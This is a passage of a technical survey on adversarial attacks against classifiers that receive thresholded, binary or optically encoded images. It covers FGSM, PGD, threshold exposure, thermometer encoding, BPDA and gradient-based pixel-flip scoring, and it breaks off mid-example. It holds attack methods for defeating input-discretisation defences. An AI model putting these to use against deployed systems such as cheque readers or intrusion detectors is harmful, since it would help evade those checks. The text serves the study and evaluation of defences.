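# Adversarial robustness of classifiers on binarised and physically encoded inputs

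## Adversarial examples, binary images and classifiers built from physical devices

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong although people still classify it correctly. Most research on adversarial examples deals with continuous pixel values, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Some classifiers instead receive binarised inputs, in which every pixel or feature is 0 or 1, usually because software has compared a grey value with a threshold. Others carry out part of their computation in a physical process, such as the interference of light. Standard attacks do not work on either group without changes, and an attack that fails for technical reasons can be mistaken for evidence that the classifier is robust.

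The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the subject to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy's group and Biggio's group independently found a general method, which was to write the attack as an optimisation problem and follow the gradient. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples".

### Margins, targets and what the attacker knows

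A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the score of class $i$ on input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. The margin is

$$M(x) = Z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x),$$

the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. An attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. If an image of a 3 scores 7.1 for "3" and 5.8 for the runner-up "8", the margin is 1.3, and an alteration that brings it down to 0.4 has made progress even though the label has not changed yet. Margins do not compare across systems: multiplying every score by ten multiplies the margin by ten and changes no decision.

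A targeted attack tries to make a classifier choose a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven objectives for targeted attacks on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The most effective objective pushes the margin $\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')$ down to zero, where $x'$ is the altered image, $t$ is the target class and $Z_i$ is the classifier's logit for class $i$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did worst, and the best and worst objectives differed in quality by about a factor of three. A poor choice of objective can therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is. The choice of target also matters, and Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one chosen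 at random.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and any defence. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may be the scores or, in the harder case, only the final label. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and then tries the result on the real target.

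Evaluators favour white-box attacks because a classifier that resists the best-informed attacker should also resist the others. This inference fails if the attacker's gradients are missing or misleading, a problem called gradient masking.

### Measuring the size of a change

"People still see the right answer" is hard to compute, so researchers usually replace it with a limit on the change $\delta = x' - x$. Three measures are in common use:

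- $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$
- $L_2$, the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$
- $L_0$, the number of pixels with $\delta_i \neq 0$

An attacker can only flip pixels in a binary image, so each $\delta_i$ is $-1$, 0 or 1. After $k \geq 1$ flips, $L_0$ is $k$, $L_2$ is $\sqrt{k}$ and $L_\infty$ is 1. An $L_\infty$ limit below 1 therefore rules out every change, while a limit of 1 allows any number of flips. Since $L_2$ depends only on $L_0$, the attacker's limit becomes a flip budget, which is a maximum number of flipped pixels, or Hamming distance.

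Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, define the attack as finding, among all binary images within $k$ pixel flips of the original, the one for which the classifier has the least confidence in the correct class. Checking every image is impractical for all but the smallest values of $k$, because a 784-pixel digit has about 2.4 trillion variants with exactly five flips.

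Each flip also changes a pixel completely, from black to white or white to black, and a single flip in the middle of a blank area is easy to see. For binary images, a sensible requirement is often that the result stay legible, meaning people still read it correctly even if they notice the alteration. The number of flips only roughly measures legibility, since it ignores where the flips are.

### FGSM and PGD

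The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which is large when the classifier does badly on the correct class $y$, and $\theta$ are the classifier's weights. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\varepsilon$ is the $L_\infty$ limit. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full permitted amount in the direction in which the loss rises.

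Such small changes add up across many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $d$ pixels and every weight has size $m$. Changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$, with the sign chosen to push the score in the same direction, shifts the score by $\varepsilon m d$. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{d}$. For a 784-pixel digit, the chosen signs therefore shift the score 28 times as far as random ones typically do. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where black to white is 1, FGSM gave a simple linear-type classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST.

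Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride:

$$x_{j+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x_j + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_j, y)\big)\Big).$$

The index $j$ counts steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an $L_\infty$ limit, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, and in practice to the valid brightness range too. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already used this loop under another name in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*.

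In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. The conjecture applies to attackers who have correct gradients and to inputs that can change smoothly.

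Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small network to 98.63% accuracy on MNIST. At $\varepsilon = 0.15$, its accuracy fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD with 20 steps of 0.01. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by almost 28 points.

Both formulas require pixel values that can change by a fraction. In a binary image, rounding each pixel back to 0 or 1 removes a step of 0.01.

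### Where binary inputs come from

Scanned text is the most familiar source of binary images. Software that reads cheques, invoices and number plates typically converts the scan to black and white before classifying it. Balkanski and colleagues found that changing one pixel often made Tesseract, a popular open-source text reader, return a different English word. Cheques are harder to attack because the software reads the amount twice, in digits and in words, and flags a mismatch. An attacker has to change both readings to the same wrong amount.

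Event cameras also produce binary data, but as events rather than frames. Each pixel sends an "on" event when its brightness rises by a set amount and an "off" event when it falls. The classifier's input is a stream of these events, each with a position, time and sign.

Some binary inputs are not images. A malware detector, for example, may work from a list of yes/no features, such as whether a program requests a certain permission. The altered program must still run and work as intended, much as an altered image must stay legible. NIST notes that attacks developed for continuous data tend to produce examples that break such constraints.

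The remaining source is display hardware that can show only two levels, which is common in optical computing.

### How light carries an image

A light wave at a given point has an amplitude $A$ and a phase $\varphi$, its position within the cycle of the wave. Physicists combine the two in one complex number, $E = A e^{i\varphi}$. A detector records only the intensity $|E|^2 = A^2$, so the phase leaves no trace until waves overlap. When two do, the detector records

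$$|E_1 + E_2|^2 = A_1^2 + A_2^2 + 2A_1A_2\cos(\varphi_1 - \varphi_2).$$

Two equal waves in step give $4A^2$; half a cycle apart they cancel. Optical classifiers compute with these sums.

A light beam can encode an image in its brightness, with each pixel setting how much light passes, or in its phase, with each pixel setting a delay. In a binary image coded by brightness, flipping a pixel switches a contribution of $A$ to the field on or off. With phases of 0 and half a cycle, a flip turns $+A$ into $-A$, which changes the field by twice as much. The same flip budget can therefore allow a larger change to the field on one optical set-up than on another.

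A spatial light modulator (SLM) sets the brightness or phase of light pixel by pixel, usually by applying a voltage to a layer of liquid crystal. A digital micromirror device (DMD) is an array of tiny mirrors, each either on or off, that writes a binary pattern into a beam. In *Few-Shot Neuromorphic Vision in a Nonlinear Photonic Network Laser*, Ng, Dranczewski and colleagues (2024) used a DMD with 1280 by 800 mirrors. For digits, the DMD's controller thresholded each image at the midpoint of the brightness range. For pictures that needed greys, they used dithering, in which several mirrors represent one grey pixel and the share that are on sets its brightness. Since one image pixel may cover many mirrors, a flip budget must be specified in either pixels or mirrors.

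### Kinds of physical classifier

A physical classifier does part of its computation through a physical process instead of digital arithmetic. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into hardware that reproduces a digital network's operations one by one and hardware that performs whatever computation its physics produces, with training designed around that computation. Four kinds of physical classifier are relevant here.

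- An interferometer mesh is a grid of small optical circuits, usually on a chip, each of which splits two beams, shifts their phase and recombines them. Together they multiply a list of inputs by a matrix.
- Diffractive layers are patterned surfaces that light crosses in turn, spreading and interfering between them. In the simulated design of *Photonic AI* (2026), the trained patterns steer light towards one detector region per class, so the scores are amounts of light.
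- A scattering medium mixes the light in a complicated but fixed way that nobody has trained. A simple digital classifier then learns to interpret the output.
- An analogue memory array stores weights as electrical conductances. Inputs arrive as voltages, and the currents that add up along each wire are the weighted sums.

The categories can overlap. *Photonic classification on a single diffractive layer* (Pekgöz and Yüce, 2024), for example, used a single spatial light modulator both to show the image and to act as the classifying layer.

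### From scene to readout

The longest version of the path from the world to a decision runs

scene → sensor → threshold → encoder → device → readout

and an attacker can act at several points along it.

| Link | What happens | What an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | An object or page stands in some lighting | Ink, stickers, projected light |
| Sensor | A camera or scanner turns light into grey values or events | Light inside the camera's optics |
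| Threshold | Each grey value becomes 0 or 1 | Grey values before it, bits after it |
| Encoder | A DMD or SLM writes the image into a beam | The displayed pattern |
| Device | The physical process transforms the signal | Nothing, unless the attacker sabotages the hardware |
| Readout | Detectors, often with a small digital classifier, produce scores | Nothing, though the attacker may read the scores |

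Few systems have every link. A cheque reader passes its bits straight to ordinary software, and laboratory optics often start from a stored data set instead of a scene. The system of Ng and colleagues covers the later links. After the threshold, the DMD shapes laser pulses that strike a network of tiny waveguides 150 micrometres across. The light scatters through the network and triggers more laser emission. A spectrometer records the resulting spectrum, and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, uses it to identify the digit with 96.03% accuracy. Ng and colleagues did not attack the system. At its rate of up to 100 images a second, measuring every single-pixel flip of one 28 by 28 digit would take about eight seconds. This speed makes a hardware-in-the-loop attack practical, in which the search uses outputs from the real device.

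The physical effects an attack must survive depend on where it enters the system. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) shone patterned light from a low-cost projector onto real objects, and had to model the projector and camera in the optimisation. *CAPAA* (2025) also uses a projector, and models the whole process of projecting and photographing with a neural network. In *Light Lies* (2021), the attack alters the light inside the camera's optical system, after it has left the object. An attacker who can write directly to the DMD avoids these physical effects, so success there does not show that an attack printed on a page would work.

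### A digital classifier behind a sensor, or a physical one

In the first of two cases, the classifier is ordinary software and only its input comes from the physical world. In an early demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier, although the attack did not account for the camera. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests the same kind of system with printed and scanned voting bubbles, where dithering and misalignment can erase part of the adversarial perturbation. In this case, the attacker may have the classifier's exact gradients and has to guess only what happens to the input before it reaches the classifier.

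In the other case the classifier itself is physical, and even its builder cannot obtain exact gradients. The attacker works from a differentiable digital simulation of the hardware. Momeni and colleagues list detection noise, misalignment and material flaws among the things such simulations can miss. A "white-box" attack on an optical device is therefore partly a transfer attack, from the simulation to the device. Two early examples date from 2022. *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network* fooled an interferometer mesh with most of its altered images, which looked only slightly noisy. *Physics-aware Complex-valued Adversarial Machine Learning in Reconfigurable Diffractive All-optical Neural Network* demonstrated attacks experimentally on diffractive layers, using SLMs for both the layers and the input images.

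Papers on optical classifiers often use "robust" to mean tolerant of random faults. Pekgöz and Yüce report more than 90% accuracy on road signs with 13% noise, and *Robust class-gated single-pixel diffractive optical neural network with random-aberration-aware training* (2026) finds that training with random phase errors also makes a network tolerate shifts in the detection area. Such results are useful to engineers but are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, who chooses the direction of every change. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a digital network that misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training. Training with random noise of the same size per pixel reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

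## What thresholding does to a small change in the input

An attacker who alters the ink on a page or the light that reaches a sensor acts before the threshold and can change grey values by a fraction. The classifier receives only bits, because a threshold $\tau$ turns a pixel of brightness $x_j$ into 1 if $x_j \geq \tau$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5 and the attacker may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.03$. A pixel at 0.30 can reach 0.33 at most, so its bit stays 0 and thresholding erases the change. A pixel at 0.48 can reach 0.51, so its bit changes from 0 to 1 and thresholding magnifies the change more than thirtyfold.

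Under an $L_\infty$ limit, the attacker's real budget is therefore the number of pixels within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, call this number the threshold exposure:

$$H_\varepsilon(x) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\{|x_j - \tau| \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

No permitted change can flip more than $H_\varepsilon(x)$ bits. If the exposure is zero, every permitted change leaves the binary image the same, so the attack must fail. Otherwise the attacker can flip only exposed pixels, but in almost any combination, because each pixel has its own allowance.

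Whether thresholding favours the attacker depends on how many pixels lie near the threshold. If a score is a weighted sum of $d$ pixels with weights of size $m$, the attacker can shift it by about $\varepsilon m d$ on grey values. After thresholding, only pixels within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can flip, but each flip moves the score by $m$. If brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a share $2\varepsilon$ of the pixels can flip, and about half of those can flip only in the direction that helps the classifier. The other $\varepsilon d$ flips shift the score by $\varepsilon m d$, the same as before. Thresholding therefore makes this kind of score harder to attack when fewer than about $2\varepsilon d$ pixels lie within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold, and easier to attack when more do.

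### The histogram and the choice of threshold

MNIST digits suit thresholding unusually well because few of their pixels are near mid-grey. Coutinho and colleagues count 81% of the test pixels as exactly 0, and most of the rest are nearly white. With a threshold at 0.5, a change of up to $\varepsilon = 0.15$ could flip 30% of pixels if brightness were spread evenly, but it can flip only 2.9% of MNIST pixels, or about 23 per digit.

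Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that with a budget $\varepsilon$ of about 0.3, the attacker could flip 47 of the 784 pixels in the median MNIST image. That gives $2^{47}$ possible binary images, roughly 140 trillion. For images with fewer such pixels, they could run the classifier on every reachable binary image to check whether any attack within the budget works. They proved that none does for 96.43% of 10,000 test digits at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but for only 4.31% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Nearly all of the drop came from images with too many combinations to check, so it is not evidence that attacks on those images succeed.

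Moving the threshold changes which pixels an attacker can flip. With a threshold of 0.1 on MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could flip any blank pixel. The threshold is safest in an empty stretch of the histogram of pixel values, provided it still separates the values the classifier needs to tell apart. Chen and colleagues give the example of one-pixel images in which one class lies near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns them all into 1, whereas a threshold of 0.8 would separate the classes and leave a gap of about 0.2 on each side.

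They also tried choosing the levels from the data. One method takes the most common pixel value as a level, discards all values within a set distance of it, and repeats. This works where pixel values form separate clusters, but they found none in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. With 300 colour levels, an attacker could reach about $300^{276}$ discretised images from the median photograph.

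### Several thresholds per pixel

A single bit per pixel discards all shading. Thermometer encoding keeps some of it by comparing each pixel with several thresholds and storing one bit per comparison. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a pixel at 0.7 becomes 1110. Crossing one threshold flips one bit, whereas going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) in ordinary binary flips all four.

Each added threshold is another point where a small change can alter the code, and the exposure now counts all of them. This makes the exposure a looser limit on the number of possible flips, because a pixel midway between two thresholds may be able to cross either one but not both at once. With $b$ evenly spaced thresholds, the lowest lies at $1/(b+1)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the share of MNIST pixels that can change their code is 2.9% for one threshold, 6.1% for two and 10.3% for four. For six thresholds it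 is 100%, because the lowest is then at about 0.143, which is within $\varepsilon$ of every blank pixel.

The effect of a small change depends on the spacing of the thresholds as much as on their number. A Gaussian thermometer sets each pixel's thresholds from that pixel's mean and standard deviation in the training data, which gives finer resolution where values are common. Coutinho and colleagues give the example of a pixel with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.05, whose four thresholds fall between 0.758 and 0.842. Raising its value by 0.1, from 0.75 to 0.85, changes the code from 0000 to 1111.

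### Weightless neural networks

Coutinho and colleagues measured these effects on weightless neural networks, which store binary patterns in memory instead of learning numerical weights. In WiSARD, the standard design, a fixed pseudo-random map sorts the input bits into groups called tuples. Each class has one memory table per tuple. When WiSARD trains on an image of a 3, it records each tuple's pattern in the matching table for "3". To classify a new image, it counts how many tuples have a pattern recorded in each class's tables and chooses the class with the highest count.

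The study compares three architectures:

- Standard WiSARD uses exact tables, with four evenly spaced thresholds per pixel and 50 tuples of 48 bits.
- Bloom WiSARD has the same layout but replaces the tables with Bloom filters, compact hashed memories that never miss a stored pattern but sometimes report one that training never stored.
- BTHOWeN uses Bloom filters that count how often each pattern occurred, and ignores rare ones. It has six thresholds per pixel, set by a Gaussian thermometer, and 96 tuples of 49 bits.

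Coutinho and colleagues prove that a Standard WiSARD prediction is safe if the exposed bits fall in $q$ tuples and the correct class leads by a margin above $2q$. Changing a tuple alters any class count by at most one, so the correct class can lose at most $q$ and a rival can gain at most $q$. The guarantee is probably of little use at larger budgets. With 50 tuples the margin cannot exceed 50, so the guarantee cannot apply once 25 tuples are exposed. At $\varepsilon = 0.15$, an average digit has about 81 exposed pixels.

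The first test raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1 at random. Standard WiSARD's accuracy fell from 94.80% to 94.71% and Bloom WiSARD's from 94.75% to 94.55%. BTHOWeN, the most accurate of the three on clean images, fell from 95.20% to 10.12%, about what guessing would give. With random noise of $L_2$ length 3, the two WiSARD versions stayed above 93% and BTHOWeN fell to 13.14%.

These architectures differ in several ways, so Coutinho and colleagues then changed only BTHOWeN's thresholds, from Gaussian to even spacing. Clean accuracy dropped by about one point, to 94.16%, and accuracy under the two kinds of noise rose to 94.33% and 91.88%. On 100 test images, the $\pm 0.1$ noise flipped an average of 613 of 4,704 bits with Gaussian thresholds and 52 with even ones. This is strong evidence that the encoding caused the collapse. However, the noise budget happened to favour even spacing. The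 lowest evenly spaced threshold is at 0.143, so noise of 0.1 could not flip a bit in any blank pixel, but noise of 0.15 could have.

**Simulated annealing.** Random noise rarely crosses a threshold, so the next attack on Standard WiSARD crossed thresholds deliberately. It used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a step that makes the objective worse, but less often as a "temperature" falls. The objective was to lower the margin divided by the sum of all class counts. Each step moved one random pixel just across a neighbouring threshold, with the total $L_2$ change limited to 3. The search ran for up to 5,000 steps on each of 200 images.

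An $L_2$ budget lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels, including ones far from any threshold. Raising a blank pixel to 0.5 flips it, and a budget of 3 allows 36 such flips. With six thresholds, raising a blank pixel to 0.143 is enough for its first flip, so the same budget allows 441.

| Thresholds per pixel | Blank pixels flippable at $L_2 = 3$ | Annealing success | Pixels exposed at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ | FGSM transfer | BIM transfer | MI-FGSM transfer | PGD transfer |
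|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 62.0% | 2.9% | 3.87% | 8.69% | 7.43% | 4.18% |
| 2 | 81 | 75.5% | 6.1% | 7.09% | 13.57% | 15.00% | 8.22% |
| 4 | 225 | 90.0% | 10.3% | 21.15% | 30.99% | 25.45% | 17.12% |
| 6 | 441 | 95.0% | 100% | 23.61% | 35.66% | 39.68% | 30.80% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0% throughout, so the extra thresholds changed it very little. The annealing rates include images that WiSARD already misclassified. Without those images, the rates range from 60.2% to 94.8%.

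Even so, the rates probably understate the weakness. The temperature starts at 10 and falls by 0.1% per step, reaching about 0.067 after 5,000 steps. If the class counts add up to 100, a step that loses one point of margin worsens the score by about 0.01, and at that temperature the search still accepts it 86% of the time. The search is therefore close to a random walk across thresholds, and a greedier one would probably succeed more often.

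**Surrogate transfer.** WiSARD's memory tables have no gradient, so for the last attack Coutinho and colleagues trained a small conventional network to imitate its outputs and attacked that network with $\varepsilon = 0.15$. Besides FGSM and PGD they used BIM, which is PGD without a random start, and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to BIM. The attacks fooled the surrogate on 89% to 95% of the images that WiSARD classified correctly. The table gives the share of those successes that also fooled WiSARD.

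Attacks transfer better with more thresholds, as expected from the greater exposure, but the increase is not proportional. From four thresholds to six, the share of exposed pixels rises almost tenfold, while no attack's transfer rate even doubles. Exposure limits how many bits can change but doesn't measure how much the classifier depends on them.

The study also covers intrusion detection classifiers, which label network traffic as normal or as an attack, using three public data sets and between 1 and 32 thresholds per feature. FGSM examples made on a surrogate model with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ lowered mean accuracy by 35.89 points for Standard WiSARD and 24.58 for Bloom WiSARD. Random noise with the same limit lowered it by 24.48 and 13.54 points, respectively. Evenly spaced thresholds did better than Gaussian ones under random noise, but for Bloom WiSARD the two tied under FGSM.

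Accuracy understated the damage. On the two-class version of the CICIDS data set, Standard WiSARD remained 84.18% accurate on average under perturbation while labelling 85.17% of attacks as normal. The 85.17% includes attacks that the detector missed before any perturbation. Because the perturbations changed features freely, including in combinations that real traffic could not produce, these results do not establish that an intruder could evade the classifier.

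### Thermometer encoding as a defence

Weightless networks need binary inputs. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same code as a defence for ordinary neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that near-linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable. If so, giving a network a separate input for each brightness level might help, because its response no longer has to be linear in brightness. Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for the encoded inputs, called LS-PGA, and trained networks on the examples it produced. They reported that accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST and from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10.

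The CIFAR-10 result was overturned the same year. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, well below the roughly 80% it had under the white-box attack, LS-PGA. A white-box attacker can also run the transfer attack, so LS-PGA must have missed some adversarial examples.

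A threshold function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive stages, so the gradient with respect to the grey pixels is also 0, and gradient attacks such as PGD have no direction to follow.

The simplest remedy is the straight-through estimator, an older device for training networks that contain such steps. The attacker runs the real threshold on the forward pass but treats it on the backward pass as if it had left the image unchanged. For a classifier $f$ behind a preprocessing step $g$,

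$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker thresholds the current grey image and computes the gradient at the resulting binary image. They then apply the gradient step to the grey image, clip it to the permitted range and repeat. A grey pixel may change over many steps without affecting the classifier until it crosses the threshold.

Athalye and colleagues generalised this into backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which any smooth function close to the troublesome step can replace it on the backward pass. For a thermometer code with $l$ levels, they replaced bit $k$ with

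$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1),$$

which gives the true bit when rounded up. It is a crude stand-in. Its slope is 1 for bits that are already on and 0 for the rest, so the gradient contains nothing about the next threshold up.

On a thermometer-encoded network without adversarial training, LS-PGA had left 50% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. BPDA, which uses a stand-in for the threshold, left 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full one. On the adversarially trained version, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network without the encoding. Athalye's group attributes the lower accuracy to training against a weak attack. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) also produced adversarial examples for the encoded network, using substitute models instead of a stand-in for the threshold.

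Chen and colleagues used BPDA to find out where discretisation helps. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, putting a threshold of 0.5 in front of an ordinary network raised its accuracy under attack from 0.00% to 75.39%. For an adversarially trained network, the threshold raised it from 92.72% to 97.32%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, the threshold raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0.00% to 38.07% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but lowered its clean accuracy by 14 points, and it made the adversarially trained network worse. On CIFAR-10, rounding each colour channel to eight levels left an ordinary network with 9.12% accuracy under attack, even though the attacker could change each channel by only 2 steps out of 255. Retraining on the rounded images raised that to 28.13%. Thresholding does help on MNIST, but largely because of how MNIST's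 pixel values are distributed.

### When the stand-in misleads

The smooth stand-in for the threshold should be used only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on both passes made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding. The attacker is then optimising against a smooth classifier instead of the real one, so moving a pixel almost to the threshold appears to help even though its thresholded value stays the same.

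The shape of the stand-in matters little for $L_\infty$ attacks on a single threshold, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and any stand-in that rises everywhere gives the same sign. Chen and colleagues used a smooth curve that, for two levels, simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-20(x-0.5)})$ at their MNIST setting. Its slope is 5 at the threshold and about 0.0009 at a blank pixel, yet PGD takes the same size step in both places. Under an $L_2$ limit, where step sizes follow the gradient, the straight-through estimator uses some of the allowed change on pixels that have no chance of crossing the threshold, while the curve concentrates the change on pixels close to it. A much steeper curve brings back the problem of zero gradients, because the computer rounds its smallest slopes to 0.

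All of these gradients measure the effect of a tiny change to the current binary image, but a flip changes a pixel by a full unit. If the classifier's output is strongly nonlinear as the pixel goes from 0 to 1, the gradient can give the wrong size or even the wrong sign for the flip's effect. An attacker who flips bits directly faces the same problem.

The straight-through estimator also relies on preprocessing changing the image very little, which is true of thresholding a clean digit but not a photograph full of mid-greys. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) based a defence on breaking this assumption. Six existing preprocessing methods, including bit-depth reduction, failed against BPDA, while methods that distorted the image strongly and at random resisted it. This resistance may mean only that the attacker needs a better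 differentiable approximation of the preprocessing.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that compress each image before classifying it. They trained a neural network to imitate the compressor and used the network's gradients on the backward pass. This attack and PGD through the compressor's own gradients were their two most effective, and the straight-through version was less effective. For JPEG, whose rounding step they smoothed, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell to 0.24% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Accuracy stayed at about 21% for some learned compressors that fill in realistic detail, and Räber and colleagues argue that this is not an effect of bad gradients.

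Attacks that use approximate gradients also need more steps, so *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests its defence, which cleans images before classification, with both 20 and 200 BPDA steps.

### Input quantisation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose and test rounding as a defence. Hummel and colleagues rounded their PGD examples for MNIST to 16 grey levels, which raised accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ from 32.47% to 46.56%. They generated the examples against the undefended network and present the result only as an illustration.

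The gain may come almost entirely from rounding making the change smaller. With 16 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, a blank pixel raised to 0.15 rounds down to 0.133, and a white pixel lowered by 0.15 also ends up 0.133 from its original value. This in effect cuts the attacker's budget by a ninth. Without any defence, the network had 75.14% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and 32.47% at 0.15, and linear interpolation gives 46.7% at 0.133. An attacker who knew about the rounding could instead choose changes that it makes larger.

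Rounding can also weaken the attack. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) finds that simply rounding a continuous attack's output to yes/no features makes malware detectors look more robust than they are.

In *QCLR*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate defence for models that recognise human actions from the 3D positions of a person's joints. Their module rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.1 and later replaces some of the network's internal features with the nearest entries in learned codebooks. They report substantially better robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks on three existing models, which they credit to rounding absorbing small changes and breaking the gradient. Only the absorption would still help against an attacker with a good stand-in for the gradient, and it has limits. If coordinates are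 spread evenly, a budget of 0.01 puts a fifth of them within reach of a rounding boundary, and a budget of 0.05 puts all of them within reach.

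## Turning a gradient into a choice of pixels to flip

An attacker who can write the binary image directly, for instance by editing a file or controlling a micromirror device, can flip up to $k$ pixels but has no grey values to adjust. A gradient can still help choose which pixels to flip, but not in the way FGSM uses it.

### Why FGSM fails on bits

After an FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$, the attacker has to round each pixel back to 0 or 1. If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, rounding restores the original image, because a black pixel rises no higher than $\varepsilon$ and rounds back to 0, while a white pixel falls no lower than $1 - \varepsilon$ and rounds back to 1.

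If $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5, every black pixel with a positive gradient turns white and every white pixel with a negative gradient turns black. The other pixels don't change because they are already at the limit of their range. FGSM therefore makes either no flips or every flip that matches the sign of the gradient. If the gradient signs were evenly mixed, a 784-pixel digit would get about 392 flips, and no choice of $\varepsilon$ would give seven. Balkanski and colleagues give the same two reasons for abandoning gradient steps on binary images.

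### The flip score

For a small change $\delta$, the loss $L$ changes by approximately $\sum_i \delta_i \, \partial L/\partial x_i$. A binary pixel can change in only one way, by

$$d_i = 1 - 2x_i,$$

which is $+1$ for a black pixel and $-1$ for a white one. Substituting this for $\delta_i$ gives the flip score, the first-order estimate of how much the loss rises if pixel $i$ flips:

$$s_i = (1 - 2x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

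A flip should hurt the classifier if its score is positive and help it if the score is negative. In this approximation, the scores of several flips add up, so the best set of at most $k$ flips consists of those with the highest positive scores, up to $k$ of them. An attacker who wants to lower the margin $M$ can set $L = -M$.

The factor $1 - 2x_i$ matters because the largest gradients may belong to pixels that cannot move any further in the gradient's direction. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), which attacks the bits of a network's stored weights instead of its inputs, faces the same problem. Adding the sign of the gradient to a bit can take it outside the range from 0 to 1, so the attack uses a truth table to determine which bits flip.

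The score also depends on how the software encodes the image. If black and white are $-1$ and $+1$, a flip changes the pixel by $-2x_i$. Many networks also rescale their inputs. Rescaling all pixels equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but rescaling each pixel separately can change it. The attacker should therefore differentiate with respect to the original 0/1 pixel.

### An example with six pixels

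Suppose the margin is $M(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with $b = -0.45$ and the values below.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value $x_i$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
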